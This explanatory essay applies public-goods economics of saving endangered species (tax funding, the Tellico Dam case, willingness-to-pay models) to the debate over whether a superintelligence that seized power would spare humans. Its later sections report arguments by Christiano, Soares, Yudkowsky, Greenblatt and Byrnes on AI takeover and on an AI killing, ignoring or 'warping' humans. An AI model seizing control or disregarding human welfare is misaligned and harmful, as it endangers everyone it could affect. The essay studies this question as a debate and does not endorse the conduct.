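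Taxes pay for nearly all the official work on endangered species in the United States. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Federal and State Endangered and Threatened Species Expenditures*, agencies reported spending $834.8 million in the 2022 fiscal year, including $801.4 million by federal agencies. The total comes to a little over $6 per American household for well over a thousand species. The households in Lew's survey valued the recovery of one population of whales at hundreds of dollars.

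Compulsory taxes solve the problem of collecting the money, but officials and legislators still decide where it goes. Agencies spent $4.1 million on the tiger salamanders of Sonoma County, California, and $4,000 on the Jollyville Plateau salamander in Texas. All the listed amphibians together received about $13 million, not counting land purchases. The Sonoma salamander may need a thousand times as much money, but nobody set these amounts by adding up what people would pay. A tax also can't match everyone's valuation, because people who value the species at nothing, or would pay to be rid of it, owe the same dollar as people who want to save it.

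### Why a law needs organisers

Getting the tax or the law passed takes effort, and that effort is itself a public good. A person who stands to gain $9 from a $1 tax has little reason to spend an afternoon campaigning for it, and would benefit just as much if somebody else did.

Suppose the $1 million cost of saving the species falls on ten landowners, who would each have to leave $100,000 worth of timber standing. Each would be willing to pay a lawyer $20,000 to stop the law. Ten people can also meet, agree on a plan and notice if one of them fails to pay. They may well defeat the law even though its million supporters stand to gain ten times as much in total as the landowners would lose. The economist Mancur Olson made this argument about small and large groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* in 1965.

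People who organise large groups usually have some additional reason to do it. Staff draw a salary, politicians want the credit, and members enjoy belonging. None of these rewards depends on the total value the public places on the species, so the campaigns that get organised aren't always the ones that would do the most good.

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 is only an apparent counterexample, because very few people knew when it passed that they would end up paying for it. The Senate passed it 92 to 0, the House approved the final version 355 to 4, and President Richard Nixon signed it that December. The Act forbids federal agencies to do anything likely to wipe out a listed species, forbids people to kill or harm listed animals, and lets any citizen sue to enforce it. Legislators were thinking mostly of whales, eagles and grizzly bears, and no small group of landowners had yet formed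 to oppose it.

### The snail darter and the Tellico Dam

In August 1973, a few months before the Act became law, the biologist David Etnier discovered the snail darter, a fish about three inches long, in the Little Tennessee River. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency, was building the Tellico Dam on the river, and the reservoir would flood the fish's only known habitat.

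Hiram Hill, a law student at the University of Tennessee, and Zygmunt Plater, who taught law there, petitioned the government to list the snail darter. The government listed the fish in 1975, and Hill and Plater sued the following year. In June 1978 the Supreme Court ruled for them, six to three, although the dam was almost finished and had already cost more than $100 million. *The Revealed Demand for a Public Good* (2010) recounts that the Court concluded Congress had regarded the value of endangered species as "incalculable". On that reading, nobody needed to find out whether the public valued the fish at more than the cost of abandoning the dam.

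Congress then changed the Act so that a committee of senior officials, soon nicknamed the God Squad, could exempt a project even if a species died out as a result. In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt Tellico. One member, Charles Schultze, President Carter's chief economic adviser, pointed out that the dam was not worth even the cost of finishing it.

The dam's supporters in Congress bypassed the committee by attaching an exemption to a spending bill for energy and water projects. Senator Howard Baker and Representative John Duncan, both of Tennessee, backed the exemption. The House accepted it almost without debate, the Senate agreed by 48 votes to 44, and Carter signed the bill that September. The authority closed the dam's gates in November 1979.

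Taxpayers across the country paid for the dam, a few cents or dollars each, while the jobs and lakeside land were in one part of Tennessee. Spreading costs thinly makes it possible to fund the protection of a species, but it also made it possible to fund the dam that threatened one.

The lawsuit delayed the dam but did not save the river. The snail darter survived, in good part through luck. Biologists had moved some of the fish to another river and later found more elsewhere, and the government took the snail darter off the endangered list in 2022. In 2025 a team led from Yale University argued that it was an eastern population of the stargazing darter and had never been a separate species.

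Still, the case shows why a general law can protect a species that hardly anyone has heard of. Nobody surveyed Americans about the snail darter in 1975, and the total value they placed on it would probably have been small. But Congress had already passed a law covering every listed species, so a student and a teacher could stop a $100 million project for several years without needing a million people to care about that particular fish.

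### What coalitions do besides pay

The Act is still in force as of early December 2026, but *DOJ defends rule rescinding 'harm' definition* (Fortozo, 2026) reports that on 14 September the government stopped counting the destruction of a species' habitat as "harm" to it. In a memo that day, the head of the Fish and Wildlife Service told staff that if nobody directly intends to hurt an animal, the ban does not apply, however serious the injury.

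Administration officials say that this returns the law to what Congress wrote, since the verbs around "harm" in the Act, such as "hunt" and "trap", describe deliberate acts against animals. Conservation groups reply that filling in a pond also kills the fish in it.

The dispute shows that one thing a coalition contributes besides money is attention. The government proposed the change in April 2025 and finalised it on Friday 10 July 2026, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rolls back a key protection for imperiled wildlife* (2026). Nine groups sued the following Tuesday, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Seeks to Protect America’s Wildlife From Trump Administration* (2026). To sue that quickly, somebody had to have followed the rule for more than a year and have a lawyer ready. Very few of the people who value grizzly bears at a few dollars would have known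 that the rule existed.

Coalitions also sue, and other environmental groups and 21 attorneys general have brought cases over the change in several courts. In October the Justice Department asked judges in four of the cases to rule for the government without a trial. If one group settles or runs out of money, the others can carry on. The Fish and Wildlife Service's figures for spending on species protection leave out litigation.

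But the ability to sue depends on laws that can change. The committee that turned down Tellico in 1979 has since exempted oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico. *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis* (Farah, 2026) reports that a federal judge then threw out a challenge to the government's analysis of that activity, because the exemption had left nothing to decide. A permitting law that President Trump signed on 3 December 2026 cuts the time for suing over energy projects from five years to 150 days, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026). That may be enough time for a large group with its own lawyers, but probably not for a student writing a term paper.

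Supporters of the new law think the groups already have too much power. In *Congress backs divisive reform to foundational environmental laws*, Brown (2026) quotes Representative Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, as saying that the groups "profit by dragging out the process" until projects become too expensive. The groups do have some interest in conflict. The Natural Resources Defense Council tells potential donors that it has filed more than 60 lawsuits against the Trump administration, and offers to match their monthly gifts six times over. A lawsuit gives donors something to feel good about, and one about a bear will probably raise more money than one about a snail. But it is hard to see who would do this work if nobody could raise money from it.

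Campaigners often point to the Act's results as evidence that the effort is worthwhile. Bittel (2026) writes in *Extinction Is Forever, Intentional or Not*, an article for the council, that only 32 of the roughly 1,700 species listed since 1973 have gone extinct. The figure is encouraging, but it comes from one side of the argument and doesn't show how many species would have died out without the Act.

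Coalitions also last longer than their members. John Muir died in 1914, but his Sierra Club is one of the nine groups that sued in July 2026. A lone owner's protection may end when the owner dies. People who want weaker protection also have lasting organisations, such as the ranchers' groups that have complained about the "harm" rule for years. Republicans loosened parts of the Act during Trump's first term, the Biden administration reversed the changes, and Trump's officials are now loosening it again.

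## When one agent holds all the resources

An agent that owns the whole $100 billion can't rely on anyone else to pay, so the species survives if the agent thinks saving it is worth $1 million. The remaining question is how much an agent this rich would pay to satisfy a slight preference.

### The holder's decision rule

Call the holder's resources R, the cost of saving the species c, and the value the holder places on its survival e. The holder also gets some value, u(R), from having R to spend on everything else. Saving the species leaves R − c, so the holder pays if:

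e > u(R) − u(R − c)

The right-hand side is the value of whatever else the money would have bought. When the cost is a small part of the holder's resources, this is very close to the cost multiplied by the value of one extra dollar, which mathematicians write as u′(R):

e > u′(R) × c

Dividing e by u′(R) gives the holder's willingness to pay in dollars. Two holders with the same e can make very different offers if an extra dollar matters less to one than to the other.

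The rule assumes that the value of the species simply adds to the value of everything else. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Public Goods* make the same assumption to simplify a model with two givers. Under this assumption, e stays the same however rich the holder becomes. That could be wrong in either direction, since an agent might lose interest in snow leopards as its other projects grow, or have more time for them.

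### What an extra dollar is worth

Suppose first that value is logarithmic, as it was in the model of voluntary giving, so u(R) = ln R. An extra dollar is then worth 1/R, and the test becomes:

e > c/R

If saving a species costs $1 million and an owner has $100 billion, c/R is one in 100,000. Each of the million people would give $10 out of $100,000, so each has an e of one in 10,000. An owner who cares as much as they do easily passes the test, and so does an owner who cares a fifth as much.

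If the money raises the species' chance of survival without guaranteeing it, the holder multiplies e by the increase in that chance. Each percentage point is then worth up to $100,000 to the holder, the same amount the million people together would pay for it.

The slight preference saves the species here because the owner is so wealthy. With the same e and only $1 billion, the owner would pay at most $100,000 and the species would die out. The owner needs at least $10 billion for the rescue to be worthwhile. An agent that is still growing richer could therefore permanently lose a species that it would gladly have saved later.

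Now suppose that value is linear, so that u(R) = bR and every dollar is worth the same amount, b, however many the holder already has. The test is:

e > bc

The amount the agent would pay does not depend on its total resources, R. If it would pay $10 when it owned $100,000, it would still pay $10 when it owned $100 billion. An agent that wants to build as many copies of a machine as possible, and values the billionth copy as much as the first, behaves this way because it always has an equally good use for more money. It saves the species only if it would rather have the species than another $1 million worth of machines.

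An agent can also have both kinds of value at once, with u(R) = ln R + bR. The test then has two terms:

e > c/R + bc

As the holder gets richer, c/R shrinks towards zero but bc stays where it is. The most the holder will pay is eR/(1 + bR), which never exceeds e/b. Suppose that e is still one in 10,000 and that b is one billionth per dollar:

| Holder's resources | Most it would pay for the species |
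|---|---|
| $100,000 | $10 |
| $10 million | $990 |
| $1 billion | $50,000 |
| $100 billion | $99,000 |
| $10 trillion | Just under $100,000 |

This agent never saves the $1 million species, however rich it becomes. At $100,000, though, no survey could distinguish it from a purely logarithmic agent, because the linear term lowers its offer by only a tenth of a cent. A person or a machine could behave for years as if it would always give a fixed share of its wealth to a minor concern, then stop once its wealth passed the range anyone had observed. Much of the dispute over whether a superintelligence would spare something it slightly values depends on whether its values include a linear term.

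### The same $10 million

In the logarithmic model, the million people would ideally spend naw/(1 + a) on the species, where n is the number of people, w is each one's wealth and a is how much each cares about the species. With a at one in 10,000, that came to about $10 million. The formula depends on n and w only through their product, which is the society's total wealth. If one owner with the same a held all of that wealth, n would be 1, w would be $100 billion, and the ideal spending would still be about $10 million.

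With logarithmic value, the Samuelson condition sets spending on the species at *a* times total private spending, which is the same whether a million people do the private spending or one owner does. For example, a million people who each give one ten-thousandth of their wealth give one ten-thousandth of the total, and so does a single owner who gives that fraction.

So the $10 million in this case depends on how much money the society has and what share of it goes to the species, and adding up many small concerns has no separate effect. If the million people had $10,000 each instead of $100,000, they would be just as numerous and care just as much, but the total would be only $1 million.

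Concentration does change how much the society spends. In the model, n equal owners who share the $100 billion and give voluntarily spend a total of about $10 million divided by n. Two owners who don't coordinate spend $5 million between them, ten spend $1 million, and a million spend $10. A single owner spends the ideal amount without a tax, and so avoids any loss of work and trade that a tax would cause.

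This surprisingly good result for the lone owner depends on the logarithm and on the owner caring about the species as much as the million people did.

### Between a fixed sum and a fixed share

Linear value makes the holder offer a fixed number of dollars, and logarithmic value makes it offer a fixed share. Real preferences could lie between the two or beyond them. A convenient way to cover the whole range is to let willingness to pay rise with resources to the power s. The holder has a million times what each person had, so it would pay:

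$10 × 1,000,000ˢ

The holder's offer is $10 at s = 0 and $10 million at s = 1. The million people's combined valuation is $10 million whatever s is, because each of them still has $100,000. The species therefore always costs less than their combined valuation, but it costs less than the holder's offer only if s is above five sixths. Raising s by 0.05 doubles the offer.

Economists call s the income elasticity of willingness to pay, the percentage by which willingness to pay rises when income rises by 1 per cent. *Limited Substitutability, Relative Price Changes and the Uplifting of Public Natural Capital*, a working paper by Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2024), estimated it for people at about 0.8, using 861 pairs of average income and average willingness to pay. The journal version, *Global Evidence on the Income Elasticity of Willingness to Pay* (2025), lowered the estimate to 0.59, with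 a margin of error from 0.45 to 0.72, using 735 pairs from 396 contingent valuation studies in 74 countries. Most of these studies asked about benefits of nature such as clean air, scenery or flood control. For the 343 estimates that involved biodiversity, the figure was 0.77. The paper also discusses an older analysis of 46 biodiversity surveys, which found 0.38.

The dollar amounts below are illustrative arithmetic based on the $10 example. None of these researchers studied a single holder.

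| s | Origin of the figure | The holder would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fixed sum | $10 |
| 0.38 | Older biodiversity analysis | $1,900 |
| 0.59 | Drupp and colleagues, all benefits | $35,000 |
| 0.77 | Drupp and colleagues, biodiversity | $417,000 |
| 0.8 | Superseded estimate | $631,000 |
| 1 | Fixed share | $10 million |
| 1.2 | Assumed, for comparison | $158 million |

On every survey estimate, a holder whose offer grew with wealth the way people's offers do would let the species die, although the million people value it at ten times its cost. The biodiversity estimate is the most relevant and the closest to the point at which the holder would save the species. Its margin of error runs from roughly 0.6 to 0.95, which gives an offer between $40,000 and $5 million.

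The elasticity, s, reflects how easily money makes up for the loss of nature. If market goods were a perfect replacement for a species, so that $10 worth of other things always made up for losing it, a richer person would still offer only $10. The harder the species is to replace, the faster the offer rises with wealth. In the standard model that Drupp and colleagues use, s is the inverse of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one good replaces another. Their s of 0.59 gives an elasticity of substitution of about 1.7, and any value above 1 means that market goods count as substitutes for nature.

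Baumgärtner, Drupp and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Income inequality and willingness to pay for environmental public goods* that income inequality lowers a society's total willingness to pay for environmental goods if they are substitutes for manufactured goods, and raises it if they are complements. According to a University of Freiburg statement on the study, the data suggest that many of the things nature provides are substitutes at current levels of consumption.

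Ordinary inequality lowers the total only slightly. If half of the million people had $150,000 and the other half $50,000, an elasticity of 0.59 would lower the total from $10 million to about $9.7 million. In the extreme case, where one holder has everything, the same effect lowers the total to $35,000.

### Why human figures may not carry over

The average income in the surveys was about $38,000 a year, so using them to predict the behaviour of an owner of $100 billion is a very large extrapolation. There is also some evidence that the elasticity rises with income. It was 1.91 among the quarter of estimates with the highest incomes, against 0.67 for the lowest quarter. At 1.91 the holder would offer $2.9 trillion for the species, 29 times its total wealth. That is impossible, so the figure should not be applied to the very rich. The estimate is also shaky, because splitting the sample at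 the median instead gives 0.68 for the lower half and 0.71 for the upper.

The elasticity also varied by continent, from 0.82 in Europe to 0.28 in Asia. At the Asian figure, the holder would pay less than $500. Part of the variation probably comes from the data, because the surveys covered different goods and different people. None of them asked the same person at an income of $30,000 and again at $300,000. Contingent valuation may also understate the effect of income if, as one critic has argued, respondents judge what amount is reasonable from the prices in the questionnaire. Drupp and colleagues think this is hard to verify but accept that it would make their elasticity too low.

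The revision from 0.8 to 0.59 suggests how much any such error matters. Drupp and colleagues also applied their estimates to the World Bank's accounts of the value of forests, where the revision lowered the recommended increase from about 60 per cent to 40 per cent. For the single holder, it lowers the offer from $631,000 to $35,000. An estimate that is good for comparing countries or projecting a few decades of economic growth can be of very little use for a millionfold jump in resources.

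Better surveys wouldn't solve another difficulty. People's willingness to pay rises with income partly because more pressing wants, such as housing and medical care, take up a smaller share of the budget, though new wants may replace them. A human who became enormously rich would at least start with human wants. An agent of another kind might have one project that absorbs resources without limit, or it might run out of things it wants early and have plenty left for minor concerns. The survey data don't show which is more likely.

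### When one member gains enough to pay alone

In some societies between the extremes of a million equal people and one owner, somebody is rich enough to save the species alone. Mancur Olson called such groups "privileged" in *The Logic of Collective Action*. At least one member of a privileged group would want the good provided "even if he has to bear the full burden of providing it himself" (quoted in Reuben and Riedl, 2007, *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*).

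Suppose that one of the million people has $20 billion and the others share the remaining $80 billion equally, with about $80,000 each. If everyone would give one ten-thousandth of their wealth to save the species, the rich person would pay up to $2 million and each of the others up to $8. The total valuation is still $10 million. But the rich person can now pay the whole $1 million and be better off, and the other 999,999 people benefit without paying. Olson called this the exploitation of the great by the small.

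The group is privileged only because its richest member's offer grows with wealth. If value were linear, the person with $20 billion would offer $10 like everyone else, and the group would not be privileged. Someone who isn't especially rich could also make the group privileged by caring far more than the others, but that preference would no longer be slight.

Olson's idea implies that inequality can be good for public goods. de Meza, Itaya and Myles (1997), in *In praise of inequality*, proved that making incomes unequal enough for only the rich to provide a public good can raise a society's welfare. The result is clearest when there is one good and everyone has the same tastes. Itaya, Mizushima and Myles (2025), in *Does Equal Income Maximize Social Welfare*, show that with several goods, changes in income inequality affect welfare over some ranges but not others.

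In the main example of *Wealth inequality and collective action* (Bardhan, Ghatak and Karaivanov, 2007), farmers use their own land together with a shared irrigation system. Moving land to the richer farmers gives them more reason to maintain the canals. But a farmer who already has a lot of land gets less out of each extra field than a poor neighbour would, so giving all the land to one person wastes much of it. The best distribution in their model is far from single ownership, with equal wealth among contributors, equal wealth among non-contributors, and a gap between the two groups.

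Field evidence is mixed on whether inequality helps communities cooperate. In rural Mexico, richer villagers took the lead in organising work against soil erosion, and studies of irrigation in southern India found local elites playing a similar role. But inequality had a negative effect on 132 community-maintained projects in northern Pakistan, and in the Indian Himalayas, pine forests were better conserved where land ownership was more equal. In a privileged group, the rich member gains enough to pay for the shared good alone. Many of these villages instead needed work from everyone, and a rich landowner can't easily patrol a forest in person.

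*Playing nice in the sandbox*, a study of shared resources, reports a further condition on Olson's argument from work by Bardhan and Jeff Dayton-Johnson. Inequality helps only if the task involves something like a large start-up cost, so that small contributions achieve little. The $1 million rescue fits that condition well because the society must raise the full amount or lose the species, but many real conservation programmes can proceed in small steps.

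### Rich members in the laboratory

Reuben and Riedl tested privileged groups with 81 participants in Amsterdam. Participants played ten rounds in groups of three, and each received 20 tokens a round to keep or put into a common fund. In an ordinary group, each token in the fund returned half a token to every member, so giving raised the group's total earnings but lowered the giver's own. In a privileged group, one member chosen at random received 1.5 tokens for every token in the fund. That member gained by giving everything, whatever the other two did.

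Ordinary groups contributed an average of 13 out of a possible 60 tokens, and privileged groups contributed 26. Almost all of the difference came from the favoured member, since the other two gave about as much as people in ordinary groups. This is roughly what Olson's theory predicts, but even privileged groups contributed less than half of what they could have.

The favoured members gave only 17 tokens out of 20 on average, although every token they kept cost them money. They tended to give less after the others had given little, seemingly to discipline free riders by the only means available. When the experimenters let people pay to reduce each other's earnings, ordinary groups raised their contributions to 47 tokens and privileged groups only to 37. That difference could be due to chance, but privileged groups certainly no longer had an advantage. The two less-favoured members responded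 weakly to punishment, perhaps because they thought the person who gained most should pay.

A billionaire who could save a species alone has a reason to hold back if he resents the many comfortable people in his country who could chip in but don't. An agent that holds all the resources doesn't have this reason, because nobody else could contribute.

Experimenters have also varied wealth instead of the benefit from the good. Lange, Schmitz and Schwirplies (2021), in *Inequality, role reversal and cooperation in multiple group membership settings*, report that in experiments with a single public good the rich usually give a smaller share of their money than the poor. *Playing nice in the sandbox* suggests that unequal groups often do badly partly because poorer members wait for the richer ones to give more, and the richer ones don't.

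The pattern was different when groups had to raise a fixed amount and choose what to spend it on. Corazzini, Cotton and colleagues, in *Pro-Rich and Progressive*, gave the four members of each group 34, 48, 62 and 76 tokens a round. A public good needed 132 tokens, and if a group fell short, the contributors lost what they had put in. Each member had a different favourite good, worth only slightly more to them than the others. No member had enough tokens to fund a good alone, so these were not privileged groups in Olson's sense.

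The groups succeeded in 57 per cent of rounds, and in about 96 per cent of those successes they funded the richest member's favourite good. In the first round, 40 of the 45 poorer participants put at least one token towards it before they had seen what the richest member or anyone else would do. Participants couldn't talk or lobby, but they seem to have expected everyone else to pick the richest member's good, which made it the sensible one to support. Where members had different favourites but equal wealth, groups succeeded in only 34 per cent of rounds.

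In the groups that cooperated best, the richest members gave up about 62 of their 76 tokens to exert their influence, while the poorest members gave about 24 of their 34.

This is a milder version of what happens when one agent holds all the resources. The richest member's slight preference, worth 12 points on a payoff of about 160, still determined what the whole group funded. The three poorer members together held 144 tokens, enough to fund a good without the richest member's help. But the experimenters gave each of them a different favourite, so the study doesn't show what would have happened if all three had wanted the same good.

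## Many varied people and one mind: the chance that anyone cares

A single owner has to care about the species at least a little before price matters. In the earlier examples, all one million people would give up $10 for it, so it made no difference whose tastes the owner had. Real people vary much more. Some would pay hundreds of dollars for a whale, and many would pay nothing. Lew assumed an extreme version of this pattern for households outside Alaska, with 1 per cent paying and 99 per cent not paying.

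### One person in twenty

Suppose each of the million people has a 5 per cent chance of caring about the species. Those who care would pay $200 and the rest would pay nothing, so the average is still $10.

The number of people who care now depends on chance. For n people who each care with probability q, and who pay v if they do, the expected total and its standard deviation (roughly, how far the total typically lands from the expected figure) are:

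expected total = nqv

standard deviation = v × √(nq(1 − q))

With a million people, the expected total is $10 million and the standard deviation is about $44,000. The total would fall below the $1 million cost of the rescue only if fewer than 5,000 people cared, and the expected number is 50,000. A shortfall that large is more than 200 standard deviations from the mean, so the species will almost certainly be saved if the society can collect the money.

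Suppose a lottery gives the whole $100 billion to one of these people, who keeps the same tastes and would still give the same share of their wealth. Someone who would have paid $200 out of $100,000 would now pay the same 0.2 per cent, or $200 million, which would easily save the species. But 19 out of 20 possible winners would offer nothing.

The expected offer is 5 per cent of $200 million, or $10 million, the same amount the million people would have offered together. But the species' chance of survival has dropped from near certainty to one in twenty.

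The same average can hide very different odds:

| Who would pay | Expected total from a million people | Standard deviation | Chance that a lottery winner saves the species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, $10 each | $10 million | None | 100 per cent |
| One in 2, $20 each | $10 million | $10,000 | 50 per cent |
| One in 20, $200 each | $10 million | $44,000 | 5 per cent |
| One in 1,000, $10,000 each | $10 million | $316,000 | 0.1 per cent |

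A government deciding whether to tax everyone to save a species needs only the average amount people would pay, which is the figure usually quoted from a survey. To predict what one owner would do, you need to know what share of people care at all.

Variety can also help the species. If willingness to pay for biodiversity rises 0.77% for each 1% increase in wealth, as Drupp and colleagues estimated, an owner who started out willing to pay $10 would offer only $417,000, and the species would certainly die out. An owner who started at $200 would offer about $8.3 million. Choosing the owner by lottery would then save the species one time in twenty if people's preferences vary, but never if everyone starts at $10.

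A lottery winner is at least typical of the population, but people who end up owning everything usually got there another way, and someone who sets out to own everything may care less about owls than the average person does.

### One mind with many parts

Paul Christiano argued in 2023, in an exchange with Nate Soares, that a single mind can be more like a population than a single random draw. He pointed out that human preferences are a jumble and vary within each person as well as between people. If an AI also has many messy preferences, a tiny share of them is likely to favor kindness to weaker agents. The more independent the preferences are, the more separate chances there are that one of them will.

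Suppose a mind has m parts, and each is kind with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is kind is:

1 − (1 − p)^m

If each of a million parts independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being kind, the chance that at least one is kind is about 63 per cent. If either all the parts are kind or none is, the chance is one in a million. Between these extremes, the parts might fall into independent blocks, with all the parts in a block kind or none. The chance is then about 9.5 per cent with a hundred thousand blocks and 0.1 per cent with a thousand.

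The expected number of kind parts is one in all of these cases. Much like the lottery, correlation changes the chance that any part is kind without changing the average.

These numbers are illustrations, and Christiano did not give values for p or m. It isn't clear how to count the parts of a mind. A large neural network contains billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, but training adjusts them together, so their number is a poor guide to how many independent chances there were. Christiano's argument requires only that the preferences be varied enough for a very small share to be kind, and he thought a trillionth might be enough.

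### Why each part needs a budget

Suppose exactly one part in a million is kind, and the owner divides its $100 billion equally among the parts. The kind part gets $100,000, a tenth of the cost of saving the species. The rescue would need ten kind parts, and when the expected number is one, the chance of getting ten or more is about one in nine million.

So the argument works only when the thing to be saved costs a minute share of what the holder has. With $1 trillion, one kind part would be enough. This explains why people who apply the argument to superintelligence talk about billionths and trillionths. Ryan Greenblatt estimates, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), that keeping humans alive would probably cost a superintelligence well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. (Redwood Research is an organisation that works on AI safety.)

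A more basic problem is that the parts may not have budgets. A person who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents just buys peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of their fruit money on apples. One of Greenblatt's critics used this example to argue that a mind can care slightly about humans and still never spend anything on them, because there is always something it likes better. Linear value raises the same problem.

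Greenblatt replied that this describes a slight preference, whereas by slight caring he meant that an agent would still give up a billionth of its resources after learning how enormous they were. He thinks this kind of caring is fairly natural, and points out that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy, or kill aliens for their resources when leaving them alone would mean sacrificing so little. His critic thought the pattern was common in humans and in committees, but unlikely in an AI that had learned by trial and error to pursue a goal.

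Another commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* described two further ways an AI could care slightly about humans and still do nothing for them. It could give each of its concerns a small share of its resources, but have so many concerns that the losses from slowing down for humanity outweigh humanity's share. Or it could choose the best use for each star system separately, without allotting shares, and never rank humans first. The commenter saw no good reason to think Greenblatt's version more likely than the other two.

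The most important question in the argument about a mind with many parts is probably whether a part that cares would control any resources. In a society, a person who loves owls has a bank account, and neighbours who don't care about owls can't spend the money in it. Within one mind, nothing obvious guarantees the owl-loving part resources of its own. Christiano's definition allows for them, since he suggests treating the mind as an economy of smaller agents that have struck a bargain and asking what fraction of them were kind beforehand. But a part can bargain only if the others lose something when it refuses.

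Yudkowsky and Soares raise a different objection in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that an AI would pick up preferences from whatever concepts it came across, as they think humans do, but they suppose for the sake of argument that it did. One preference "among millions or billions" might then be for free people to get what they want. They still expect a bad result, because preferences within a mind interact. People who want to preserve nature also hate suffering, so with enough power they might remove parasites from nature. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them in some ways.

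The formula assumes independence in the narrower sense that one part's being kind doesn't change the chance that the next part is kind. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept that assumption and the 63 per cent, and still deny that the kind part would get to act by itself. People in a society also interfere with one another's charities, but those who donate to create a bird reserve usually succeed.

The same formula gives the chance that some part of a mind wants to be rid of the species. If that preference is as likely as a preference to keep the species, a mind with a million independent parts also has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one part that holds it. Christiano deliberately set spite aside because he was answering the claim that an AI would be so indifferent to humans that it would use them as raw material.

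### The only example so far

Christiano's evidence that traces of kindness are common comes from humans, the only kind of intelligent mind anyone has observed. He thinks it safe to say that humans would collectively devote much more than a millionth of their resources to protecting the preferences of whatever weak agents happen to exist. He found it odd to be confident that an AI would be a million times less kind than that. As he read them, Soares and Yudkowsky gave about a 90 per cent chance that an AI would devote less than a trillionth of its resources to this.

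The figure of a millionth is easy to believe. In 2022, American agencies spent $834.8 million on threatened species, so about 32 millionths of the country's output of roughly $26 trillion went to this cause alone. But saving a species is not quite the same as respecting what its members want. Soares doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense, because they would be tempted to improve the creatures they were helping.

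Another weakness of this evidence is that the money came from a whole nation, through taxes, while the question is about one mind. In the example where one person in twenty cares, the society as a whole would give up a ten-thousandth of its wealth for the species, a hundred times Christiano's threshold, although 95 per cent of its members would give nothing. Most real people probably do care a little about some weak creature, but a national budget can't establish that, since a committed minority could produce the same figure.

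Critics could also object that humans, like any species, might look at their own quirks and wrongly decide that they must be common. Christiano agrees that this would be a mistake for art, because humans ask about art only because they happen to make it. He thinks kindness is different because any species about to build a powerful AI will want to know whether the AI will be kind to it, whatever its quirks.

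### Contingencies that add and contingencies that multiply

Yudkowsky answers that human kindness depended on a long series of accidents. Soares had argued in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022) that there are many ways to achieve what niceness achieved for early humans without being nice. Yudkowsky and Soares give the fullest version of the argument in *Human Values Are Contingent*, on the website for their book.

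One guess is that early humans needed to predict one another, and that the easiest way was to use their own brains as models of other people's. The brain didn't fully separate pretending from feeling, so people wince when they see a rock land on someone else's toe. An AI doesn't start with a humanlike brain, so it can't take this shortcut and has to learn about humans as something unlike itself.

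Warm feelings towards friends, lovers and relatives blurred into general goodwill because evolution was working with brains that couldn't yet handle these relationships by explicit reasoning. Aliens who were good at arithmetic before they became social might instead have tracked who shared 50 per cent of their genes and who shared 12.5 per cent. Cultural accidents mattered too. Yudkowsky and Soares think the Christian belief that God made all people helped end slavery, and they aren't sure humanity would have arrived at universal moral concern without it. They would be sad, but not shocked, to find that only 1 per cent of alien species cared about outsiders. They think an AI trained to solve artificial problems and predict human text is much less likely to care than an alien.

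Christiano had already responded to an earlier list of this kind, which had about ten items by his count. He agreed that each item might have made humans kinder, but saw no reason to think humans had been unusually lucky with all of them. Humans could easily be an extreme case if kindness came from a single accident, but if it came from ten separate contributions, a species that missed some would probably get others, and the total would tend to average out.

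His reply works if the contributions add up. Suppose there are ten independent factors and a species has an even chance of having each one. If any single factor is enough for a trace of kindness, only one species in 1,024 has no kindness, but if kindness requires all ten, only one in 1,024 has any.

*Human Values Are Contingent* describes a situation closer to the second case, in which human culture had its effects because of the particular brains it was working on. Another species would have reacted differently at each step, and the differences would have compounded. This seems plausible for a belief that every sentient being deserves to be happy. But Christiano asks about traces, and a trace could come from any one of the ten, so his side of this argument is easier to defend.

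Christiano also thought that AI training has its own factors favouring kindness. AI systems learn by imitating people, many of whom are kind, and their developers reward them for seeming kind. Yudkowsky thinks such rewards produce something other than kindness. His analogy is that evolution gave humans appetites for rich food and sex, and humans used their intelligence to invent ice cream and condoms, which satisfy the appetites without serving the purposes behind them. Christiano responded that similar and apparently weaker pressures had left humans with real kindness, so it was unclear why they should fail completely in an AI.

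Christiano found only one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped human motives before humans were very clever, and culture then changed too fast for evolution to keep up. Developers, by contrast, keep training an AI as it becomes more capable, so enough training would remove kindness if it got in the way. He accepted this but doubted that a trace of kindness would make a system much worse at its training tasks.

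Soares restated Christiano's reasoning this way. Humans are the only minds anyone has seen, so the chance that another mind cares might start at about 50 per cent. Arguments about accidents could lower this to perhaps 10 per cent, but not to 0.1 per cent when the caring is incredibly weak. Soares then wrote that the conversation was pushing him somewhat towards thinking that an unfriendly AI would keep existing humans around and "warp them" in some direction it preferred, instead of killing them. He thought the argument plausibly supported a chance of at least one in 1,000. This was a partial concession about whether an AI would care about existing creatures in some form, but he remained sceptical that the caring would do them much good.

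### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

In his notes, Greenblatt estimated about an 85 per cent chance that a superintelligence that had seized power would be at least slightly motivated to keep humans alive. But this figure includes outside reasons, such as payment from aliens who would like humans to survive. In the later discussion, he gave about a 35 per cent chance that AIs would care enough for their own reasons to devote more than one ten-billionth of their resources to keeping humans alive. In another comment, he put the chance of slight kindness above 50 per cent.

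Others thought these figures far too high. One reader put the chance that an AI would want humans to live because of preferences from its training at only 1 per cent, and the chance from all reasons combined at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Steven Byrnes, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), expects a superintelligence to be callously indifferent to whether anyone lives or dies unless researchers invent new techniques to prevent it. He considers the objection that both humans and today's language models are evidence against this, but keeps his view.

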